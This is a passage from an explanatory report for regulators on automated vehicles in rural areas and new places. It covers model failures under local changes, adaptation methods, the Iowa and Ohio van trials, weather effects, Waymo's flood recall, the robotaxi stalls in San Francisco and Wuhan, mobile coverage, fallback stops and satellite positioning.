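Four of the models drove well enough on the ordinary routes to justify further testing, and some of their worst results involved things that are common on rural roads. One model almost always handled familiar traffic, but collided in 87 percent of the runs in which people were walking along the lane. Models that detect pedestrians were more likely to react properly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

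Better sensors wouldn't fix all of this. One of the four models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object directly from the simulator. Its combined score still fell by 69.5 percent when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, because it had learned to react to particular arrangements of objects and not to the road being blocked. Changes that called for slowing down for something unusual, or behind it, caused a much smaller average fall of 7.2 percent.

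Gerstenecker and colleagues don't argue that these percentages apply to real roads, and commercial systems train on far more data. The paired design is still very useful to a regulator. For example, the regulator on the island in the previous section could ask for simulated tests of the same bend with and without goats before anyone drives near a real herd.

### Repairing the loss with little local data

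The usual remedy is fine-tuning. The developer records human drivers in the new place and continues training the existing model on those recordings. In the Pittsburgh experiment, adding about 7,800 scenes from the city to DiffusionDrive's training data raised its score from 75.0 to 85.8. But the test scenes were mostly on the same streets as the training scenes, so the gain on other Pittsburgh streets would probably be smaller.

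Small amounts of local driving data may not be enough on their own. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained one driving policy to imitate recordings from Boston and another to imitate eight hours of recordings from Singapore, made up of 3,200 nine-second clips. In Singapore, the Boston policy reached its goal 42 percent of the time and the local policy 55 percent. A developer can get more from a small amount of local data by choosing which recordings to use. *RoCA* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes the model on the local data for which its predictions are least certain.

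Adaptation during use needs no recordings in advance. The method that Fang and colleagues tested works in a loop as the car drives:

1. It compares where the model recently predicted the car would be with where the car actually is, and also measures how uncertain the model is about the objects around it.
2. It proposes a small change that would reduce both the error and the uncertainty. In SparseDrive the change can affect only 7,680 of about 86 million parameters.
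3. It limits the change so that the model stays close to a running average of its recent versions.
4. It keeps the change only if the new version would have predicted the car's latest position better than the old one, and otherwise undoes it.

In the three Singapore districts, this removed 8 to 45 percent of the added collisions. Even that may be optimistic for a driverless car. The recordings came from cars driven by people, so the car's actual position reflected a skilled local driver's decisions. A driverless car would compare its prediction with its own driving, and if it confidently drove on the wrong side of the road, the two would match. Fang and colleagues did run closed-loop tests, in which the driving score improved for all five models, but those covered ten simulated routes with artificially noisy images and no change of place. Software that changes itself on the road also raises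 a legal problem, because it is no longer exactly the version the regulator approved.

Practice in simulation has produced the largest gains so far. NOMAD, a method from Wang and colleagues, starts with the Boston policy, a lane-level map of Singapore, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. It places simulated cars on pieces of the map, gives each a destination, and lets copies of the same policy drive all of them. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training also penalises the policy for differing too much from the original, because otherwise it finds ways to reach the goal that no human driver would use. The whole process takes about 72 hours on a single data-centre chip.

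The success rate in Singapore rose from 42 percent to between 87 and 94 percent, depending on the version of the trained policy. Off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 percent of runs, and collision failures fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. Practice on the local map helped far more than the same amount of practice on Boston's streets. Adding the 3,200 local recordings to the practice brought only a modest further gain.

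NOMAD also dealt with the change of driving side. In one test of moving from left-side to right-side driving, a policy from Singapore drifted into the oncoming lane on a Boston curve and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After practice on Boston's map, all four cars in the same scene kept right and reached their destinations. This is encouraging for the invented island, where the top gap in the table is turning across traffic while driving on the left.

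NOMAD doesn't help with most of the other differences between places. Its simulation has no cameras and gives every car the positions of nearby vehicles and the road directly, so it can't reproduce the effects of rain or dust on perception. The other road users are copies of the policy, so the simulation doesn't include goats or local drivers who take the middle of a gravel road. Parking areas missing from the map caused trouble even in Singapore, and many rural districts have no lane-level map at all. Wang and colleagues describe NOMAD as a cheap way to adapt a policy and don't claim that the result is ready for the road.

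*CityGen* (2026) addresses the lack of camera images by generating artificial street images in the new city's style from a detailed map of that city. It needs no labelled local images, and in tests it improved perception and planning across cities. Combining such images with NOMAD's practice seems an obvious next step, but both still depend on a good map.

Large training sets reduce the need for these repairs in some places. According to Wang and colleagues, the British company Wayve has shown that a large model can drive without local data in cities similar enough to those in its training data, but needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different. This is roughly what one would expect from the academic tests, and it means the most unusual places still need the most local work.

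### A test a small country could run

A regulator can combine the better features of these studies into one local test, with the developer doing most of the computing:

1. Choose whole districts as test areas, including some of the worst roads on the list of local conditions. Ask the developer where its training cars have driven, and drop any test scene within about 5 metres of those drives. Beyond that distance, Poh and colleagues found no clear benefit from familiarity.
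2. Lock the test areas away. Nobody may use them for training, for fine-tuning or for choosing between software versions, a rule that *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) applies to its simulated towns.
3. Have local people drive a car with the developer's sensors, on many separate trips and not a few long ones. Scenes from one trip resemble each other, so the trips are the real sample size. Pittsburgh's test data came from only 22 drives, which put DiffusionDrive's 10.8-point loss somewhere between 7.7 and 15.0.
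4. Run two versions of the software on the same local scenes, the current one and one that has also trained on drives from other local districts. The gap between them shows what local data is worth. A comparison with the home city's score can't show this, because the local roads may simply be harder. A control without sensors helps here too.
5. Test both versions in a closed-loop simulator, using pairs of scenes with and without each important local hazard.
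6. Report complete failures by condition and by cause, next to the average score.

Even a regulator with no engineers of its own can require separate streets for training and testing, a locked test set and a count of complete failures, since none of these costs much.

None of these numbers is a crash rate. NAVSIM deliberately selects difficult scenes, counts crossing the road's edge by a few decimetres as a total failure, and never lets the model correct its plan. DiffusionDrive's zero scores in 10.6 percent of four-second scenes therefore do not mean that it would fail seriously every 38 seconds of driving. Nobody has established how many points on such a scale correspond to one more crash per million kilometres. If the score falls sharply on local roads, the regulator has good reason to refuse a public trial until the developer has fixed the problem. If it falls little or not at all, the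 next step is a trial with a safety driver, because only driving in real traffic can show how often the system crashes.

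## What rural and bad-weather driving has shown

The most detailed public record of automated driving on country roads comes from Iowa, where a university drove one van around the same rural loop 80 times and published both failures and successes. Ohio ran a similar project, and Minnesota and Japan have tried small shuttles. The clearest case from a commercial fleet is a Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026.

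### Iowa's 47-mile loop

When University of Iowa researchers applied for federal money in 2018 and 2019, most testing of automated vehicles took place in warm cities or used shuttles with a top speed of about 18 mph. Omar Ahmad, deputy director of the institute that ran the Iowa trial, said this on a farm-safety podcast, the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health's *What’s Happening with Automated Driving Systems on Rural Roadways* (2025). The team wanted to test in all four seasons, at highway speed, on the roads that farmers use. The project cost $7 million, according to the University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*.

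*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* (2022) describes a Ford Transit shuttle with a wheelchair lift that drove a loop from Iowa City through the small towns of Hills, Riverside and Kalona. Each circuit took about 90 minutes and included a divided highway, two-lane highways, paved roads with worn or missing lines, and gravel roads. Tractors and Amish horse-drawn buggies share some of these roads with cars doing 55 mph.

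The van ran Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. Ahmad says that commercial developers would never have let a public university study their software, and that Apollo was the best free option in 2019. The van followed a detailed map and used satellite positioning to locate itself. It detected obstacles mainly with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a co-pilot logged each time the driver took back control (a takeover).

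The team added harder driving in stages. In the first stage, in November 2021, the van drove itself for 58 percent of the route, mostly on highways. The table shows the later stages and includes every drive the team started, even a few that were not completed. The last column shows how many takeovers drivers chose to make per mile driven automatically.

| Stage | What the team added | Drives | Share automated | Takeovers | Per 100 automated miles |
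|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar 2022 | Two-lane highways, ramps | 18 | 59% | 171 | 35 |
| Jun–Jul 2022 | Towns, traffic lights | 16 | 93% | 283 | 41 |
| Oct 2022 | Gravel and unmarked roads | 10 | 98% | 180 | 38 |
| Jan 2023 | Alerts about a stopped school bus | 10 | 98% | 187 | 40 |
| Apr–May 2023 | Parking | 20 | 99% | 259 | 27 |

The takeover rate doesn't show the steady progress towards a driverless van that the share of automated driving suggests. A takeover at a junction lasts a few seconds, so it barely changes the share. In the last stage, the van drove itself for 99 percent of the distance, but the safety driver still took over 13 times per circuit.

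Even the drop from 40 to 27 takeovers per 100 miles came mostly from two new skills, parking and crossing railway tracks. Excluding takeovers for those manoeuvres, the rate was 26 in October 2022, 27 in January 2023 and 25 in the final stage. The van was attempting more difficult manoeuvres each time, though, and many takeovers were precautions. Still, a regulator who hears that a system drives 99 percent of a route by itself should ask how often a person had to take over.

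### The gravel road

On gravel, the van at first kept near the right edge, where the stones are loose and the shoulder is soft. Ahmad warns that in bad weather the loose edge can pull a vehicle off the road. Local drivers use the middle and move over for oncoming vehicles.

*Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) describes how the team corrected the van's path by moving it about 18 inches to the left on the map. The van then drove itself for 99 percent of its gravel miles, but it met only two oncoming vehicles in ten drives. It passed a large truck without help, but the safety driver took over when a pickup approached on a hilly S-bend in the glare of the sun. The lidar couldn't detect oncoming vehicles far enough ahead for the van to move aside in time, so the hardest part of driving on gravel, passing oncoming traffic, remained largely untested.

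The passengers were more easily convinced. Of the 20 passengers in that stage, 45 percent said before the ride that they would trust an automated vehicle on gravel, and 80 percent said so afterwards. A smooth ride on an empty road is weak evidence of safety, so a ministry shouldn't use passenger surveys from a demonstration to support an approval.

Paved roads without lines gave less trouble than the team had expected, because the van steered by its map and didn't need painted markings. But it took curves and a blind hill too fast, because the map contained only the legal limit of 45 mph. The team added imaginary speed-limit signs to the map before those spots.

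Many of the Iowa fixes were map edits like these. They worked, but each applied to one bend, hill or town entrance on a 47-mile loop, and Iowa has more than 110,000 miles of public road. A system that needs this much hand-tuning would be expensive to extend across even one county.

### Fast traffic and odd junctions

The van performed worst on a left turn from a side road onto Highway 22, where traffic travels at 55 mph. It completed the turn by itself in only 19 of about 70 attempts over the five later stages, and in none of the ten in January 2023. The lidar often detected approaching cars too late for the van to pull out safely.

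This is largely a rural problem because of the distances involved. Suppose a loaded van needs eight seconds to pull out and complete the turn. At 25 mph, a typical speed on a city street, an approaching car covers about 90 metres in that time. At 55 mph it covers nearly 200 metres, so the van's sensors have to detect it from more than twice as far away. Carney's *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* attributes 52 of the 259 takeovers in the final stage to turns in front of approaching traffic, more than to any other cause.

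High speed also caused one of the trial's most dangerous moments. In January 2023 the van approached a red light at 50 mph and didn't slow for a truck that had stopped there. The safety driver braked hard as a separate driver-assistance system, made by Mobileye, gave a collision warning. *Phase 5 (Connected Vehicles) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) suggests that the truck hid the traffic light and that the lidar detected the truck late because the van was moving so fast.

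The van also had trouble with traffic lights. It couldn't tell a flashing yellow arrow, which allows a left turn when the way is clear, from an ordinary yellow light. It waited for green, and the safety driver took over if cars were queuing behind (University of Iowa, 2024). At junctions with unusual angles, the software sometimes read the signal for a neighbouring lane. Ahmad recalls the van starting to move on red because another lane had green.

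Some failures were unrelated to the rural setting. A full disk left the van unable to recognise traffic lights for an entire drive. In early 2022, overlapping sections of the route in Kalona caused errors in the planning software, and on six drives the van couldn't drive itself again until the crew restarted the system at the next stop. The van couldn't reverse under automation, and it hit the kerb on six of its 20 attempts to park in Hills.

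The failure in March 2022 best shows why the van needed a driver. Its positioning unit restarted for reasons the team never found, and the van started to leave the road on a curve without warning. The driver could switch the automation back on even though the perception and planning software wasn't working. The van had no fallback, so only the driver could bring it to safety. The team later added an alarm.

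Ahmad concluded in 2025 that automated vehicles have great potential but are "not ready for prime time" without a safety driver. Ahmad thought deployment might be possible with a driver trained in the system's weaknesses.

### Ohio: the emptiest route was the easiest

Ohio tested the same software on three vans near Athens, a university town in the hilly south-east of the state, from mid-2023 to February 2024. The project cost $13.4 million, according to TRC Inc., the test centre that took part. That sum also covered two freight trucks with drivers at the wheel, which hauled goods for 11,486 miles with automation and had no safety incidents.

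The vans drove 3,822 miles, 68.3 percent of them automatically, according to the Ohio Rural ADS Project's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024). The automation disengaged 726 times, or about 28 times per 100 automated miles. That is close to Iowa's final figure of 27, though Ohio also counted the times when the system switched itself off. The Ohio report also gives a rate of 0.816 disengagements per mile, nearly three times the rate calculated from its totals. This may be an average of the rates for each run, which would give very short runs as much weight as long ones. A regulator should ask for the total miles and total disengagements and calculate the rate from those.

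| Ohio route | Character | Miles | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Partly through downtown Athens | 1,465 | 67.9% |
| Red | Narrow, hilly and winding, with gaps in satellite and mobile signals | 1,536 | 67.2% |
| Green | Most rural, few junctions | 822 | 71.2% |

The vans did best on the most rural route, where the crews also felt most comfortable. Disengagements clustered in town, around pedestrians, junctions and other traffic. Students at Youngstown State University examined 502 disengagements and found that 29 percent involved a junction and 20 percent a downtown street.

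A lack of traffic makes driving easier for the software, even if the road is worse, but it also makes the result less informative because the van rarely has to deal with other road users. The Red route better shows the difficulties rural driving can involve. Its traffic was also light, but the vans drifted from their planned path where hills and trees blocked their positioning signals.

Even on the Green route, queues built up behind the vans because they kept to the speed limit and most other drivers didn't. In other places the limit was too high for the road, and the crews asked for a new map with lower speeds. The crews couldn't adjust the speed for weather, potholes or roadworks while the van drove itself, so their only option was to take over.

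### Ice, snow and dust

On 22 February 2022, freezing rain coated the lidar on the roof of the Iowa van and blocked a large wedge of its view straight ahead. The van's Apollo software treated the blank area as empty road. The crew saw oncoming vehicles that never appeared on the screen, though roadside signs still did. Carney (2024) explains in *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report* that the software didn't detect that the sensor was blocked.

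The team dealt with this by checking the sensors at every stop in icy weather and leaving the automation off if the sensors had deteriorated. That works only with a crew on board. A driverless vehicle has to detect the blockage itself and either clear it or stop.

Falling snow alone was less of a problem. On the three Iowa drives with the most snowfall, the van drove itself for 74 to 75 percent of the route, slightly more than on most dry days in that stage. It used its map to locate the lane, so it did not depend on visible markings. But safety drivers chose when to use the automation, and their opinions of it on snowy roads were mixed.

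Snow in the air can also cause the opposite error, making the software detect objects that aren't there. When Ohio's team drove a van by hand behind another vehicle on a snowy test track, the software reported objects in the cloud of snow thrown up by the vehicle in front. The Iowa van similarly detected dust from a tractor as an object, and steered and braked slightly in response.

Minnesota's transport department had seen something similar in the winter of 2017–18, when it tested a low-speed EasyMile shuttle at its MnROAD track. The shuttle often detected falling or blowing snow as an obstacle and slowed or stopped, and its wheels slipped on ice. EasyMile's software was unrelated to Apollo, so false obstacles in snow are not limited to one program. Lidar pulses reflect off snowflakes and dust as well as cars, so any system that uses lidar has to filter out the reflections from snow and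 dust.

False obstacles matter on a fast road because drivers behind don't expect a sudden stop, although missing a real truck is worse. A stricter filter reduces false alarms but may discard a real obstacle. A regulator should ask for both error rates in snow or dust, since a developer can lower one by raising the other.

### Small shuttles in Minnesota and Japan

In 2022, the town of Grand Rapids in northern Minnesota began offering free on-demand rides in automated minivans from the shuttle developer May Mobility. The service covers about 17 square miles, and some of the vans take wheelchairs. It meets a need because the town has long winters and little public transport.

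The vans carry an operator who can take the wheel at any time, so the service can continue in a snowstorm even if the automation can't handle it. Ridership shows that people want the service. To judge the automation, a regulator would need to know what share of winter miles it drove and how many times operators stepped in.

Missing road markings, which the University of Minnesota warns about, are still an obstacle outside towns. Iowa's van used a detailed map to compensate, but few low-traffic roads have such a map.

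Japan removed the safety driver by making the task much simpler. In May 2023 the town of Eiheiji opened the country's first Level 4 passenger service, on a path that follows about two kilometres of former railway. Small electric carts follow a wire buried in the path at up to 12 km/h, while a person monitors them remotely. Kamikoani, a snowy village in the north, had introduced similar carts in 2019 with a person on board. A buried wire works just as well under snow, but the carts can go only where there is one.

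On 29 October 2023, a cart in Eiheiji hit a parked bicycle on a short, simple path that the operators knew thoroughly. Nobody was hurt, but the town suspended the service until the following March. Investigators found that the training images for the cart's camera software had included too few bicycles without riders. The software failed on a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, much as the research models of Gerstenecker and colleagues failed on simulated changes.

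The low speed helped keep the consequences small. Under moderate braking (3 m/s²), a cart travelling at 12 km/h stops in about 2 metres, while a van at 55 mph needs about 100 metres. A good record at walking or cycling speed is therefore very weak evidence of safety on a rural highway. But if a village mainly needs to connect a clinic, a shop and a bus stop, a slow cart on its own path may be the better purchase.

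### Waymo's flooded road

Waymo's cars have far better sensors and software than the Iowa van, and far more experience. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into the water.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which cars tended to slow but not stop for water on higher-speed roads, with a risk of losing control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all the driverless-capable cars with the affected software. The software detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly, so better detection alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

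The recall report gives no cause. One plausible explanation is that stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end crash, and the software had to balance that risk against the risk of driving into water whose depth is hard to judge from the surface, even for people.

Waymo restricted the whole fleet that same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. A company that owns all its vehicles can make such a change within hours, whereas a carmaker that sells driver assistance may have to wait for thousands of owners to install an update.

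But the interim remedy depends on knowing which roads flood and when heavy rain is coming. San Antonio has weather radar and long records of flooded crossings. The invented island has perhaps one rain gauge, so its regulator would have to close the low roads to robotaxis at the first sign of a storm, or for the whole wet season. Before approving the service, the regulator should ask how many days a year the closures would leave people without a ride.

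### Animals and farm traffic

In the four later stages of the Iowa trial with full counts, the van met 80 horse-drawn buggies and 44 pieces of farm equipment while driving itself, some of them on the shoulder. None of these encounters is listed among the trial's safety-critical events. The safety driver sometimes took over around buggies, cyclists and pedestrians, so the record doesn't show how the van would have handled every encounter alone.

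The co-pilots logged only two loose animals while the van was driving itself in those stages. In May 2023, a turkey ran across the gravel road. The lidar picked it up, but Apollo didn't classify it, and the van doesn't seem to have braked or steered. Driving on may be reasonable for a turkey but would be disastrous for a calf, and this one case doesn't show whether the software would have treated a calf differently.

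Volvo acknowledged in 2017 that its animal detection system had misjudged the distance of kangaroos in tests in Australia. Engineers in Sweden had developed the system around moose and deer. It used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed farther away than it was. An assurance that a car "detects large animals" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the species, the speed and the time of day. Herds need separate tests, because more cows may follow one that has already crossed.

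### Would a newer system fail in the same way?

Iowa and Ohio both used Apollo, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The Iowa software was also old by the end of the trial, and a small university team had adapted it to a van. Someone assessing a 2026 robotaxi could reasonably dismiss part of the record. It helps to separate the test vehicle's faults from the difficulties any vehicle would face in the same place.

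| Failure | Weakness of the system | Difficulty that remains for others |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't read flashing arrows | Apollo wasn't programmed for them | Little, since cities have them too |
| Read another lane's signal | Poor matching of lights to lanes | Junctions at odd angles |
| Drove on the loose edge of gravel | Lane rules meant for paved roads | Customs that differ by road and season |
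| Struggled to turn onto fast roads | Lidar detected cars too late | The need to see about 200 metres |
| Didn't notice an iced lidar | No check for a blocked sensor | Freezing rain |
| Reacted to dust, saw objects in snow | Weak filtering | Laser reflections from snow and dust |
| Drove into floodwater (Waymo) | Wrong choice after detection | Water of unknown depth |

Newer commercial systems may well have overcome much of this. Waymo says its sixth-generation sensors have a range of up to 500 metres, well beyond what the turn onto Highway 22 requires. It has fitted heaters and wipers to keep them clear, and tested in snow in Michigan and upstate New York. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, though some blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Even in Iowa, an ordinary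 collision warning sounded when Apollo failed to slow for a stopped truck.

Those are strong reasons not to use Iowa's 27 takeovers per 100 miles as a forecast for a modern robotaxi. The failures with flashing arrows, parking and full disks deserve little weight, and the range problem looks solvable with better sensors. Heaters and wipers should help with ice, but a winter test programme shows only that a company is working on the problem. A regulator still needs to know how many miles the vehicles drove in freezing rain and how many times their sensors became blocked.

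A car with better equipment can still respond wrongly to what it detects. Waymo's flood recall and its cars' entry into closed construction zones both involved current software that had been used extensively in cities. Oncoming trucks on gravel roads, loose cattle and washed-out crossings are even rarer in city driving than floods and closed construction zones. Newer systems may well handle them better than Apollo did, but city crash statistics provide little evidence either way.

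The Iowa record is most useful as a list of things to test. Several of the tests are cheap and need no public traffic. A developer can cover part of a parked car's lidar with ice and show that the car reports the blockage and will not start. On a closed gravel road, the developer can run the car towards an oncoming truck twenty times, including on a bend, and then have it follow a tractor through its dust. The developer could also test it with a foam calf and a shallow, flooded dip. If a modern system passes, the regulator can set the old Iowa failures aside for that software version. If it fails, the developer will have found the problem away from public roads.

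## Checking connectivity, positioning, maps and power

A vehicle that has passed every driving test can still stop on a country road if the mobile signal, satellite positioning, map, lane markings or external power supply fails. Each of these may be weak in a thinly populated district, and one storm can knock out several at once. A regulator needs to know what the system uses each one for, what happens without it, and how good it is on the actual route.

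### Links needed to act and links needed for help

Some systems can't work without a data link. A chatbot whose model runs in a data centre can't answer when the phone has no signal, and a remotely steered vehicle has to stop within moments of losing its connection. Other systems operate on their own and use the link only for help, as Waymo's cars do, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Software updates can usually wait until a car returns to its depot, but a car out of range won't receive an urgent restriction, such as an order to avoid flooded roads.

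A system can move from one group to the other during a trip. A car that normally drives alone but won't cross a junction until a person confirms that it may needs the link to act while it waits. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal commentary published by Stanford, argues that this should affect how regulators classify the car. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits, it is Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it is arguably only Level 3, the level at which a system may still need a person to take over.

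Unplugging the modem is an inexpensive way to test how the car handles a lost connection. The developer can do this on a closed road, once while the car is driving normally and once while it is waiting for a reply over the link. The regulator then records how long the car takes to react and where it ends up.

### How much of the countryside has a signal

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, publishes the standard figures. The coverage rows below come from ITU's *More than half of the world's population is covered by 5G* (2025), and the last row comes from ITU (2026). ITU's November release does not split coverage into urban and rural.

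| Share of people | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach of 4G, world | 99% | 84% |
| Within reach of 5G, world | 66% | 40% |
| Within reach of 5G, high-income countries | 89% | 59% |
| Within reach of 5G, low-income countries | 9% | About 0% |
| Using the internet, world, 2026 | 82% | 63% |

Coverage in some places is well below average. In low-income countries, only 38 percent of rural people can get 4G. In small island developing states, 36 percent of rural people have no mobile broadband. The figure is 21 percent in the rural Americas and 2 percent in rural Europe, so a rich region can have large gaps too.

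ITU (2025) counts the inhabitants who have a signal available, whether or not they use it. None of these figures measures coverage along roads. If 95 percent of a country's people live along 40 percent of its road length, and the masts serve only those stretches, the country can truthfully report 95 percent coverage even though 60 percent of its road length has no signal.

A signal shown on the map may also be too weak to use, or the network too busy. *Spectrum and Rural Connectivity* (Kyathari, Zagdanski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the mobile industry's association, treats rural coverage, availability and signal strength separately, and a regulator should too. Remote assistance depends mainly on uploading, because the car has to send pictures to the person helping it, but speed tests and advertisements tend to emphasise downloads.

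The post vans that film local roads can also measure mobile connectivity at little extra cost. Each van carries two phones on different networks, which upload a small file every few seconds and log the position, the delay and any failure. The vans should repeat the route at busy hours, in heavy rain and in summer, when leaves weaken the signal. The results should include the length of every dead zone as well as the total share of the route without signal, because a car at 50 km/h crosses a 200-metre gap in about 14 seconds but takes 24 minutes to cross a 20 km valley with no signal.

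### San Francisco and Wuhan

The best-documented failures of remote assistance happened in large cities. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they may go, and wait for the reply. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says this worked without notable trouble from noon, when the first lights failed, until about 5 pm. Requests then far exceeded their usual volume, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

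According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were in ordinary traffic queues, and in over 96 percent of them the car later drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the remaining 4 percent of stops.

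A few of those stops did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Delays like these grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. If 1,500 requests arrive in an hour, 300 are still waiting when it ends, and the next car to ask for help waits 15 minutes. Smith adds that sorting requests poorly could compound the delays, especially when one stalled robotaxi blocks another and staff have to free them in the right order.

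Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there ask less often. Both measures reduce the demand for help, but they wouldn't help a car that had lost its link altogether. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it could add remote assistants to match demand, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports. But it wouldn't tell the city how many cars each assistant covers, according to SFCTA. A regulator elsewhere should ask for that ratio before launch, while the company still needs permission to operate.

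In Wuhan, the connection itself seems to have failed. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road, according to a traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". A column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered their fallback, which was to stop where they were. Several drivers then ran into the back of stationary cars, though police reported no injuries.

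Passengers' experience depended on where their car stopped. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped soon after it set off. After ten minutes without help, the passenger reached customer service, was told of a network fault, opened the door and walked away. Another passenger, whose SOS button brought no help, was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived.

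*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China resumed authorising robotaxis in July after a suspension of several months. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. By early September Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes, so the lost-link explanation remains likely but unconfirmed. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, addresses this weakness by requiring the car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

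On the Fourth of July, some Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

In each city many cars stopped at about the same time, which recovery crews sized for ordinary days can't handle. If ten cars stop in a rural district with one recovery truck, and each round trip takes two hours, the last car waits about 20 hours.

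### Counting unanswered requests

A regulator can estimate how often a car will ask for help and get no reply:

unanswered requests per km = r × kp / (1 − p + kp)

Here r is the number of requests per kilometre over the whole route, p is the share of the route without signal, and k is the request rate per kilometre in the dead zones divided by the rate elsewhere.

For example, a car might make one request per 100 km and have no signal on 10 percent of its route. If requests are spread evenly, k is 1 and one request per 1,000 km goes unanswered. If requests are three times as frequent in dead zones, with the same overall rate, a quarter of them (0.3 / 1.2) go unanswered, or one per 400 km. A fleet of 20 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would then have ten unanswered requests a day instead of four.

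The even spread is the less realistic assumption, because hills and forests that block a signal also bring blind bends and animals, and few developers have tested much in such places. Even in cities, Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service expands, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Nobody has published a value of k for rural roads. A developer could estimate k by logging every request the car tries to send, including those that fail, with a safety driver aboard.

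The assumed r is about three times Waymo's rate in California, which is roughly one stop for assistance every 320 km. With Waymo's rate and a k of 3, about one request per 1,300 km would go unanswered. Bad weather can make unanswered requests more common. If a storm takes out masts and leaves 30 percent of the route without signal, the original r and a k of 3 give one unanswered request per 180 km.

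A car whose request goes unanswered might avoid being stranded by backing up to the last place with a signal or choosing a cautious action by itself. If it can resolve nine out of ten unanswered requests this way, the fleet of 20 has one stranded car a day instead of ten. On a rural route, the share of unanswered requests the car can resolve matters as much as the coverage map, so the regulator should see it demonstrated with the modem unplugged.

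### Stopping on a fast road

Stopping is the usual fallback because a stationary car can't drive into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. At 55 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels about 60 metres before braking and another 100 metres under moderate braking. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 120 metres away, the driver has to brake hard or swerve, possibly into oncoming traffic. On a road without a shoulder, the robotaxi may have nowhere else to stop.

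The danger also grows the longer the car is stopped. On a road with 100 vehicles an hour in each direction, about three drivers come up behind a car that stops for two minutes, and 200 come up behind one that waits two hours for a recovery truck. The passengers may be waiting in desert heat or at −20°C, in a place where their own phones don't work either.

When only the data link has failed, the car's sensors and steering still work, so it should drive on at reduced speed to a proper stopping place. Driving slowly on a fast road is also a hazard, but a smaller one than stopping on a bend, because the car soon leaves the bend and the difference in speed from other traffic is smaller. If the sensors or the steering have failed, the car may have to stop at once. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate fallback for each type of failure, because a single rule for all of them will usually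 be to stop immediately, wherever the car is.

To check the route, someone drives it and marks every lay-by, gateway and side road that can hold the vehicle. The longest gap between these places matters most. If two are 8 km apart, a car travelling at 30 km/h may need up to 16 minutes to reach one, whether it turns back or carries on. The company can also prevent some of these stops by checking the charge, storm warnings and road closures before a car enters a long dead zone. It should also equip the car with a way for passengers to call for help without a mobile signal, such as a satellite messenger.

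### Satellite positioning

An ordinary receiver for GPS or its European, Chinese or Russian counterparts is accurate to a few metres under open sky. That is enough to tell which street a vehicle is on, but not which lane it is in. A van 2 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 75 centimetres to spare on each side.

Correction services remove most of the error in satellite positioning. In one method, RTK, a fixed station at a precisely known position measures the current error in the satellite signals and sends it to nearby vehicles, which can then locate themselves to within a few centimetres. The station typically has to be within a few tens of kilometres, and the corrections usually travel over the mobile network, so a vehicle in a dead zone can lose remote assistance and precise positioning at the same time. Other services broadcast corrections from satellites and need no mobile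 signal. They are usually less precise, and a receiver may need several minutes to regain full accuracy after an interruption.

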